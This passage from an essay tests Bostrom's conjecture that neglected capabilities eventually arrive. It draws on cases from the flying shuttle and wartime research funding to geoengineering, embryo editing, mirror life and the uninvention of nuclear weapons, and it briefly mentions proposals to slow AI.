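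The loom itself was one real prerequisite. Kay attached his track to the swinging frame that packs each new thread into place, and the upright looms of ancient Europe had no such frame. Horizontal looms with foot pedals, which did, were common in Europe by the 13th century, as were wide looms for two weavers. This cuts the wait in Europe from thousands of years to about 500. (Chinese weavers had pedal looms much earlier, so their wait may have been longer.)

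Kay may also have needed an earlier idea. Around 1600, Dutch ribbon makers began using a loom that moved many small shuttles at once without anybody throwing them. If that gave Kay the idea, the delay before the flying shuttle was only about 130 years. But the ribbon loom was also made of wood and cord, so we would have to explain why nobody had built one sooner.

A medieval carpenter could have made every essential part of the shuttle, so materials don't explain the delay. Weak demand explains it only partly. A weaver needed yarn from several spinners, so faster weaving was less useful when yarn was scarce. But the shuttle also saved the wages of the second weaver needed for wide cloth, and woollen cloth was England's main export for centuries.

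Rewarding the inventor was a bigger problem. Weavers in Colchester opposed Kay's shuttle because they feared for their jobs. Manufacturers used it without paying him and pooled money to fight his lawsuits. He was close to ruin when he left for France in 1747. Anyone who had the same idea in 1500 would have had no English patent system to protect it, and might reasonably have kept it secret.

So the defender is right that something was missing for most of the supposed 5,000 years. For roughly the last 500, though, the main thing missing seems to have been somebody with both the idea and a reason to pursue it. One success in 500 years suggests a chance of very roughly 0.2% a year, although a single invention, chosen because it was late, is weak evidence of the usual rate. If 100,000 weavers were in a position to try, each had about a one in 50 million chance of succeeding in any given year.

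A capability with a 0.2% chance of arriving each year has an 86% chance of arriving within a thousand years, provided that the yearly chance doesn't fall. It probably didn't fall for the flying shuttle, because weavers kept throwing shuttles by hand every working day and could notice the problem at any time. A capability unrelated to anyone's daily work has no such group to keep its yearly chance from falling.

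## What research funding priorities change

If Bostrom is right, research funding priorities affect when capabilities arrive but not which ones do. The threshold model calculates a capability's arrival date from its cost and the most anyone will spend on it, so it shows how much priorities can shift that date.

### The delay that neglect causes

Suppose that two capabilities would each cost C₀ to develop today, and that both costs fall at the same rate *g*. Funders will spend up to *B* on the capability they prioritise but only *b* on the one they neglect. The first arrives after ln(C₀/B)/g years and the second after ln(C₀/b)/g years. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

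D = ln(B/b)/g

C₀ cancels out, so the delay is the same whether the capabilities would cost $1 billion today or $1 trillion. It depends only on the ratio of the two budgets and on how fast costs fall:

| Fall in cost per year | Delay if the budgets are $100 million and $10 million | Delay if they are $100 million and $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 23 years | 46 years |
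| 1% | 230 years | 461 years |
| 0% | no end | no end |

The last row applies to a capability that costs, say, $50 million. If that cost never falls, people with $100 million can have it straight away, but people with $1 million will never have it.

The other rows assume that both capabilities are too expensive at first. If each instead costs $50 million today and costs fall by 10% a year, the prioritised one arrives now and the neglected one 39 years later, rather than 46. If both budgets grow by 3% a year while costs fall by 10%, the gap between cost and budget closes at 13% a year, and the delay shrinks from 46 years to 35.

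An extra million dollars brings a neglected capability forward far more than a well-funded one, because the time saved grows with the logarithm of the budget. If costs fall by 10% a year, raising a budget from $1 million to $2 million brings a capability forward by about seven years. Raising a budget from $100 million to $101 million brings it forward by about five weeks.

Suppose the neglected capability is a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year. If neglect delays it by 46 years, the treatment would have prevented 460,000 deaths in that time, or about 150,000 if the delay is 15 years. So even if funding affects only when the treatment arrives, it still affects how many people die before then.

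The prioritised capability might save lives too, so we have to count the lives lost if moving money away delays it. Suppose it is another treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year. If funders split the $101 million equally, the prioritised treatment arrives seven years later than under the original split and the neglected one arrives 39 years earlier, which saves about 320,000 lives overall. The equal split would still save more lives than the original one unless the prioritised treatment saved nearly six times as many lives a year as the neglected one.

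### What it costs to redirect scientists

Funders can move money quickly, but scientists have spent years learning one subject and may not want to start another. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how much funding it takes to persuade them to switch.

The NIH lets scientists propose their own topics for most of its grants, but it also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that a typical competition for this money offers $2–3 million for work on a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He looked at which scientists applied, reasoning that if those who already work on similar topics apply much more often than those who would have to change direction, changing direction must be difficult.

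Getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic took a lot of money. A 2018 draft of Myers's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat those figures, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

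If a neglected field had to pay four times as much for the same work, its $1 million would buy only $250,000 worth of work. At 10% a year, that would lengthen the delay from 46 years to 60.

But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost of redirecting research.

His findings also bear on Bostrom's picture of research as sand filling a box, which depends on people leaving crowded fields for empty ones. If even a small move takes a large payment, few established scientists will move into a neglected field on their own. Students have less to give up and could move more easily, but they usually need a supervisor who already works in the field.

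### A wartime push that lasted

The effects of a change in funding can last long after the money stops. During the Second World War, the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin, rockets and other things the Allies needed. It signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At its height, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

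In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) divided American patents into *clusters*, each covering one type of technology in one county, and compared clusters that had received OSRD money with those that hadn't. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the war. By 1970, a quarter of a century after the programme ended, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

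The most extreme case was electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had its wartime radar laboratory. Electronics patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly, and by 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

Gross and Sampat found that later federal money helped the clusters funded during the war to grow, but wasn't necessary. New companies started up in these clusters and others moved in, probably because skilled people, laboratories and customers were already there. Neither the wartime contractors nor inventions that built directly on wartime patents accounted for most of the growth.

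Gross and Sampat conclude that the war permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications. They compared patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most with patenting in those it hadn't funded, both in the United States and in Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries.

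This contradicts the idea that research soon returns to its old course after special funding ends. It doesn't contradict the completion conjecture, because the study shows where and how much people invented, and people in Britain and France got electronics too. Patents also can't show what Americans would have invented if fewer of them had gone into electronics. Gross and Sampat doubt that the result would easily apply today, when research is more global, and note that many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

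But their findings do suggest that the delay formula underestimates the delay. It holds only if costs fall equally fast for both capabilities, and a field with an early lead may attract people and companies who speed up its progress. Suppose that both capabilities cost $1 billion today and that the budgets are $100 million and $1 million, as before. If the prioritised capability gets cheaper by 20% a year and the neglected one by 5%, the first arrives in about 12 years and the second in about 138, a delay of 127 years instead of 46.

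### Genes that cost money to use

We can't rerun the war without OSRD, but the race to sequence the human genome came closer to an experiment. The public Human Genome Project put every gene it sequenced into the public domain. Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. For genes that only Celera had sequenced, companies had to pay to use the data and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial work. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of them.

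In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) followed 1,682 of the Celera genes. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each one to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Some of that difference arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, leaving Celera with genes that were less promising on average. After allowing for this in several ways, Williams estimated that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

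She also tested whether the gap closed. The public project sequenced 1,047 of the Celera genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it would fall into, so the second group should be much like the first except for its extra year under restrictions. Once the restrictions had ended for both groups, researchers soon published about as many papers a year on each. But they had linked fewer of the second group's genes to traits, and that group was still behind in 2009, when the data end.

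Williams could not rule out that an extra year of restrictions had caused a permanent loss of one year of research. This result is compatible with Bostrom's view, because we would see the same gap if every discovery in the second group simply came a year late. The data therefore don't show whether researchers will eventually find all the same links. They are also a little shaky, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the years.

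The restrictions in this case were also unusual. In a later study of ordinary patents on human genes, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found no important effect on follow-on research. Celera's entry also prompted the public project to speed up, so the company may have brought genetic research forward overall, even though its restrictions delayed some of it.

### When research follows its own past

Neglect has so far only caused delays, but some economists have argued that it can permanently change the direction of technology. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models scientists who choose between improving "clean" technology, such as renewable energy, and "dirty" technology, such as fossil fuels. They choose the one they expect to be more profitable. Expected profit depends on the price of each kind of energy, the size of its market and how advanced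 its technology already is. Existing progress matters because each improvement multiplies the quality of what came before.

A technology that nobody works on stays the same. If clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, research goes to whichever is further ahead, which widens its lead. Suppose dirty technology starts twice as good as clean, and research improves whichever one scientists work on by 2% a year. After 35 years, dirty technology is four times as good as clean, and scientists have no more reason to work on clean technology than they did at the start.

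A government can shift research towards clean technology by subsidising it. If the two technologies are equally easy to improve, clean research will close the original gap in about 35 years. Profit alone will then keep scientists working on clean technology, so the government can end the subsidy. If the government waits 35 years before starting, the gap will be fourfold and take about 70 years to close, which makes the policy more expensive.

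This result challenges Bostrom's reasoning, because the neglected technology never gets easier to develop, however long research continues. But it depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that progress in dirty technology does nothing for clean technology. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is roughly true of fossil fuels and renewables, though they say their main results would survive some spillovers. But even a small spillover would matter a great deal for Bostrom's argument. Suppose that dirty technology improves by 2% a year, and that clean technology starts each year from a blend of 99% of its own previous level and 1% of dirty technology's. If nobody ever works on clean technology, it will settle at a third of dirty technology's level and then improve at the same rate. It will eventually pass any fixed standard while remaining far behind, and a neglected capability only needs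 to become good enough to work. Solar power did benefit from spillovers, borrowing a great deal from other industries.

The model also gives the opposite result when the two technologies are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Better electric motors, for example, are worth more when batteries improve. Researchers then work on whichever technology is behind, because it limits the usefulness of both, and the neglected technology catches up without any help. Scientists may also switch by themselves if the leading technology uses something that is running out, such as oil, since its rising price makes the alternative more attractive.

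In the basic model, the neglected technology loses competitiveness. People can produce clean energy from the first year, so by our definition they have attained that capability. But they never get *cheap* clean energy, which many people would want regardless of the device that supplied it. If we count that as a separate capability, and spillovers really are zero, the model contradicts the completion conjecture. If there are spillovers, the model concerns only price and timing.

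### Direction as a choice

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the broader historical argument that people with power choose the direction of technology, often in their own interests, and that others can choose differently. For instance, companies can use new machines to replace workers or to make them more productive. In a critical review, Sarewitz (2023) points out how often the book repeats that "none of this was inevitable", about subjects ranging from canals to English farming. The book also denies that technology after the Second World War was "preordained".

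One of the book's main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal, who then tried and failed to build a canal across Panama. According to the Independent Institute, the book attributes the failure to his stubborn faith in his own vision. He insisted on a canal at sea level, without locks, through hills and jungle. About 20,000 workers died, mostly of disease, before his company collapsed in 1889.

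The Panama Canal shows how Acemoglu and Johnson could be right without Bostrom being wrong. De Lesseps's choices led to thousands of deaths and ruined many investors, and a different leader might have chosen differently. But the United States took over the project in 1904, built locks and opened the canal ten years later. People gained the ability to sail across Panama despite his mistakes, though the choices determined who built the canal, when they finished it, and how many people were harmed.

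Sociologists and historians of the *social shaping of technology* school have argued since the 1980s that such choices go into the design of nearly every technology, even when nobody makes them consciously. In a 1985 essay, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why refrigerators hum. Early buyers in the United States could choose between electric refrigerators, which had noisy compressors, and gas ones, which had no moving parts and were almost silent. She argued that electric models won largely because General Electric and other big companies spent far more on developing and promoting them than the makers of gas models could.

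Here too, one technology displaced its rival, but the capability survived. Anyone who wants a silent refrigerator can still buy one that works on the rival's principle, and many hotels put them in bedrooms. But most households lost the chance to own a silent refrigerator as large and cheap as the one in their kitchen, which somebody might have developed if investors had funded the rival instead.

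The sociologist David Hess and others use the term *undone science* for research that community groups and social movements think would be useful but that nobody funds or finishes. Some of it stays undone because no company would profit from the answer or because a company would be harmed by it. In the 1990s, people living near American oil refineries wanted to know what they were breathing during leaks. Official monitors were few, and many reported averages over long periods, which hid short bursts of pollution. So residents began taking their own air samples with devices built from plastic buckets.

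This seems to support Bostrom, since instruments became cheap enough for a neglected group to do the work itself, but the residents could sample only the air of the 1990s. Nobody can now measure what their parents breathed in 1970, and if that exposure made people ill, some of the evidence is permanently lost. Neglect can therefore make some knowledge impossible to get, even if the ability to measure air pollution arrives later. A defender can reply that the conjecture covers general capabilities, not individual facts about the past. That seems right, but it leaves much of the purpose of research outside the conjecture.

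The conjecture has no deadline, so this historical work cannot refute it directly. But the work shows that who decides can affect much more than when a capability arrives.

### Why the order matters

Two worlds could end up with the same capabilities and still have very different histories. Bostrom accepts this just after setting out the conjecture, writing that its results "may depend on the order in which technologies are developed", as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance.

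The ozone layer is an example. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1957 James Lovelock invented a detector that could find traces of certain chemicals, and in the early 1970s he used it to show that CFCs were building up in the air. His measurements led Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland to work out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects us from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. If the detector had arrived thirty years later, people would still have ended up with both CFCs and a way to detect them, but CFCs would probably have done far more damage before anyone noticed.

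In 2002, Bostrom turned this idea into a principle he called *differential technological development*. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as low-carbon energy does.

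The delay formula shows how a modest sum could change the order in which two capabilities arrive, even if both would arrive without it. Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and that each year between the two carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, or nearly 10% in total. If the cost of the defence falls by 10% a year, raising its budget from $10 million to about $27 million brings it forward by ten years and removes the gap.

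Under the conjecture, everything will arrive if research continues. The order of arrival could determine whether research does continue, because a bad enough catastrophe would end it. So somebody who believes the conjecture has a strong reason to care about what comes first.

The hard part is knowing which technologies to speed up. About half the patents that resulted from NIH grants concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so funding for a defence might also speed up the threat it is meant to counter. For example, research on how a virus infects cells could help people make either a vaccine or a weapon.

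Ćirković is more hopeful in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Ćirković objects that this treats invention as almost random. He proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that governments can steer research instead of relying on surveillance to police its results. The map would not have to be complete, he argues, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part in it.

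He admits that critics may think the task too complex, and that the worst threats could come from slow social effects that such a map would not show. Their doubts have some basis, since forecasts of how many recipes new ingredients would make possible fell well short even in the simple kitchen model.

### Arriving sooner or going somewhere else

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes bringing progress forward from changing where it leads. If we bring all progress forward by a year, we reach every stage a year sooner but pass through the same stages. Ord points out that whether this does any lasting good depends on how humanity ends.

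Suppose life keeps improving, so that the first year from now is worth 1 point, the second 2 points and so on, until an asteroid ends everything after 100 years. The total is 5,050 points. If we skip ahead by a year, the first year is worth 2 points and the last 101, so we gain 100 points. But suppose the end comes instead from a technology that people develop when they reach the stage worth 100 points. Skipping ahead then also brings the end forward by a year. That leaves 99 years, worth from 2 to 100 points, and the total falls by 1 point.

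Ord thinks we know too little about which case we are in to be confident that faster progress is good overall. He suggests that we either find out more or focus on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

Funding one field usually makes it advance relative to the rest, whether or not funders intend this. Funding the neglected treatment saves 460,000 lives over 46 years. The yearly benefit then ends, because people would have had the treatment by that point anyway. If money for a defence prevents a catastrophe that would have ended civilisation, the benefit lasts for as long as civilisation does.

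## What could keep a possible capability away for good

A neglected capability can arrive centuries late without contradicting Bostrom's conjecture. The conjecture is wrong only if the capability never arrives even though research as a whole continues. That could happen if everyone who could develop the capability refuses to, or if people keep losing the knowledge it depends on. The capability would also never arrive if research ended first, but the conjecture doesn't cover that case.

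### Valuable technologies that people held back

*Restraint* is a decision not to develop a feasible capability. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has collected examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to learn whether people might hold back from dangerous AI. The project covers cases where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. It leaves out technologies that people ignored or dropped as unprofitable. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases for the project.

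One example is geoengineering, in particular cooling the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers on geoengineering a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But Heninger found two attempts at stratospheric experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. He attributes this to environmental groups, which campaigned against specific experiments, and to climate scientists, most of whom he says oppose the idea.

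Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that part of the case against experiments is circular. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this requires experiments.

The world has probably not given up trillions of dollars yet, though, because most of the benefit lies decades ahead. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has started, because the costs of warming are still fairly low and the particles would act within months or years. Heninger also assumes that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of continued warming, which many climate scientists would dispute.

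People haven't attained the ability to cool the climate through geoengineering, but their restraint may only have delayed it, and that restraint already has gaps. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes the field as limited to modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some outdoor tests.

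Cooling the planet would take millions of tonnes of material a year, far more than a few balloons could carry. Aircraft would have to carry it, and every government could see them. Heninger notes that aircraft aren't getting cheaper as quickly as computers, so falling costs may not put geoengineering within reach of a small group for a long time.

Some countries have stopped using nuclear power, but the capability has existed since the 1950s, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last in April 2023. Heninger's study of this case, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from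 less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger calculates that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Switching a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. The estimate is rough because it assumes American builders could cut their costs a lot, perhaps to South Korean levels. The direct saving would almost disappear if nuclear replaced natural gas instead of coal.

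Restraint on use can still hold back development. Korzekwa argues that because countries built fewer nuclear plants and tried fewer new designs, engineers learned less about building them cheaply. If so, restraint has delayed *cheap* nuclear power, which many people would want from any kind of reactor. But South Korea kept building and lowered its costs, so restraint in some countries didn't stop the learning everywhere. Countries can also end their restraint, as Belgium did in 2025 when it repealed the law that would have phased out its reactors.

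Heninger's last case is the *human challenge trial*, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts (2023) considers this practice slowed, not fully resisted. Researchers have run such trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera. But the first one for COVID-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines, even though the campaign group 1DaySooner had found 38,000 willing volunteers.

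Heninger attributes much of the delay to the incentives of the ethics committees that approve medical research. People blame a committee for approving a trial that goes badly, but the researchers get the credit when a trial succeeds, and hardly anyone blames the committee for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

He estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by about two months. If American deaths from the pandemic had been spread evenly over 25 months, having the vaccines that much earlier would have prevented roughly 100,000 of them. But when he compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, he gets only about 20,000.

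Even the two months are disputed. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study that estimated a saving of one to eight months. The ethicist Alex John London doubts that challenge trials would have saved any time. In *Vaccine challenge trials present ethical issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, he argues that researchers would still have had to check that the vaccines were safe for older people, and that ordinary trials check this while testing whether a vaccine works. People could already run challenge trials, and even on the highest of these estimates, holding back from them delayed the COVID-19 vaccines by only eight months.

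Korzekwa concludes from the three cases that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. He thinks scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is so small that one respected person can create or break a taboo, as Crutzen did.

He mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted. A technology might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but a company that could keep only a little of that has much less reason to pursue it. Some apparent restraint may therefore be ordinary neglect.

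None of these cases could show that people can keep a capability away for good, because even the oldest restraint on geoengineering is only about fifty years old.

### Editing embryos

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case that the project hasn't investigated. The case is useful because the restraint began before anyone could use the technology and continued as it became cheap.

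*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In 1985 the NIH committee that reviewed US gene therapy said it would not consider proposals to do this. A 1997 European treaty prohibited the practice in countries that ratified the treaty. Following these rules meant giving up very little at the time, because nobody could make a precise change to an embryo's DNA.

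The tools then got much cheaper. Before 2012, researchers who wanted to cut DNA at a chosen place often had to order a custom protein, which could cost $5,000 or more. CRISPR, a method introduced that year, let them use the same protein every time and change only a short guide molecule, with materials that could cost as little as $30.

Few of the people who developed CRISPR were thinking about embryos. Microbiologists found it while studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and a food company that wanted hardier bacteria for yoghurt and cheese ran some of the key early experiments. The other main component, in vitro fertilisation, came from infertility treatment. By 2015, other fields had supplied nearly everything that heritable editing required. That April, a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December, the organisers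 of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go further until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third child with edited genes was born the next year. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, because people who inherit a particular broken version of it from both parents are highly resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

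One small team broke a norm that most of the world's geneticists accepted, about six years after the gene-editing tool became cheap. Whether He Jiankui attained the capability depends on how it is described. He showed that a child could be born from an edited embryo, but not that anyone could make a planned change safely, because the girls' altered genes didn't match the natural protective version and the edits may not have reached all their cells.

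Governments responded by tightening the rules. Since 2021, implanting edited embryos has been a crime in China. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and that none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, the main barrier is a budget clause that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, and Congress has to renew it every year. By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo.

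In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Even if every country had agreed, the ban would have been temporary. In the same year, several American start-ups said they would work on editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million and would study whether the method could be made safe before trying to use it.

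Meanwhile, doctors use gene editing to treat patients by making changes that their children won't inherit. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for two blood disorders, in 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing drug that researchers had designed in about six months for him alone. Hardly anyone wants to stop this work, but it will probably make editing embryos safer and easier too.

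### Forbidding a goal while the parts improve

The same problem arises with *mirror life*, which nobody has yet created. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences work partly by recognising the shapes of molecules. They thought that building one was at least a decade away. Some of them had previously wanted to make mirror cells themselves, but the group recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support research with that aim.

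Since then, hardly anyone has argued for creating mirror bacteria, and the dispute is about which other research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. They aren't alive and can't reproduce, and the 2024 paper didn't call for an end to all work on them. But learning to make larger and more complex ones could bring a mirror organism closer, as could research on building ordinary cells from scratch. Ting Zhu, a biologist in Hangzhou who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were too distant a prospect to justify halting such work.

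If regulators forbid only the final goal, other research will keep reducing the work needed to reach it. At first, a violator might need a large team and many years, so funders and colleagues would have plenty of chances to notice. If the remaining work eventually took two people a few months, the ban would have to deter far more people, each harder to detect. The ban on editing embryos failed under roughly these conditions.

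If regulators forbid everything that might help someone make a mirror organism, they also block the drugs, and many scientists will oppose them. A compromise is to forbid only steps that a mirror organism would need but that have few other uses. People who want the drugs would lose little, and progress in other areas won't supply the forbidden steps. This only works if such steps exist, experts can agree on what they are, and regulators act before somebody finds a profitable use for one of them.

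One big reason mirror life should be easier to restrain than genome editing is that almost nobody gains from it. Parents might pay a lot to spare their children a disease, but a mirror bacterium would endanger the people who made it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that if a technology would do its creators far more harm than good, they have no underlying economic incentive to make it, though they might still do so by mistake. The ability to wipe out much of life on Earth sounds important in any ordinary sense. A defender of Bostrom could still say that a capability isn't "important" if nobody has a good reason to want it, in which case his conjecture would survive even if mirror life never arrived.

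### Competition against those who abstain

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general reason to expect restraint to fail when a technology is useful, in a theory he calls *military–economic adaptationism*. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt. Those that adopt technologies which make them richer or better armed tend to grow, defeat their rivals or attract imitators. Those that refuse fall behind until they copy the others or lose the power to decide for themselves. Like evolution, this process doesn't require anyone to intend it.

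A small advantage becomes large if it lasts. If a technology makes one country's economy grow 1% a year faster than another's, and the two start out equal, the first will be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 20 times as large after three. Dafoe therefore thinks that people's choices may shape technology a great deal within one country over a few decades, but that competition leaves much less room for choice across the whole world over centuries.

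Japan's experience with guns illustrates how a country without serious rivals can neglect a capability until outsiders arrive with a better version. Japanese smiths learned to make guns after Portuguese traders brought some in 1543, and by 1600 Japanese armies used them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns then unified the country, limited gunmaking to a few places and made few improvements for over two hundred years. Historians disagree about how far this was a deliberate rejection of guns, and many villagers kept theirs to protect their crops. The shoguns could do this because they had no serious rival at home and little contact with anyone abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived with far better guns, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

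But competition puts countries that abstain at a disadvantage only if whoever adopts the technology keeps the benefit. A country that pays to cool the planet cools it for its rivals too, so they don't fall behind by abstaining. Vaccines also help people in countries that took no part in the trials. Germany's restraint on nuclear power did cost it money, but $3.4 billion a year is less than 0.1% of its economy, far too little for a rival to overtake it as a result. Dafoe's mechanism should work best for weapons and for technologies that greatly increase production.

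Grace considers economic forces "feebler than commonly thought". She lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She finds genetic modification of humans a particularly good example because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement.

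Grace also mentions the moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Scientists proposed it in 1974 and replaced it with safety guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made with these methods, so the pause delayed the technology only briefly.

In most of Grace's examples, people have already attained the capability, as with nuclear energy and genetically modified food, or are still working towards it, as with a strep A vaccine. That is enough to show that people can slow a technology down, which is her purpose. But to refute Bostrom, people would have to stop one for good, and everybody capable of developing it would have to hold back. Suppose that 20 countries could each develop a technology, and that each has a 0.1% chance a year of doing so. There is then an 86% chance that at least one will develop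 it within a century. Restraint may therefore be very effective at delaying a technology and still be unlikely to last forever.

Much of the dispute over slowing AI is about how valuable a delay would be. Grace thinks people too readily treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also summarises objections from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worries that campaigns to slow AI would mostly hold back the most careful developers, and that worldwide coordination would be extremely hard. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts at restraint but rejects the view that researchers should give up on making AI safe and campaign for restraint instead. Some people want a permanent limit on how powerful AI systems can become. By contrast, in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo,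 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* describes the group as saying that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. If that is accurate, the group agrees with Bostrom about where technology is heading but still thinks it is worth trying to change when superintelligence arrives.

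### Whether people can uninvent something

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that, despite what people often say, the nuclear bomb could in an important sense be uninvented. Designing a bomb takes not only physics and documents but also *tacit knowledge*, skill that people can't fully write down and mostly learn by working with others who have it. If designers stopped designing and retired without training successors, their skill would disappear, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

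MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of people from the American weapons laboratories, who told them that good judgement took years of practice to acquire. They also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. If written information were enough, later countries should have been much faster than the first. But the Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs by 1945 and didn't test its own until 1949. Some British scientists had worked on the American project, and Britain still didn't test a bomb until 1952.

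These delays had other causes too. Both countries had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years even with perfect designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that reinventing the bomb could be easier than inventing it, because later designers would know from the start that it was possible and could buy powerful computers and other equipment that the first designers lacked.

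A later episode supports their main point. Around 1989 the United States stopped making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it used in some warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from what they had, but the results weren't good enough. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the original makers hadn't known was important. Making the material again took years and tens of millions of dollars.

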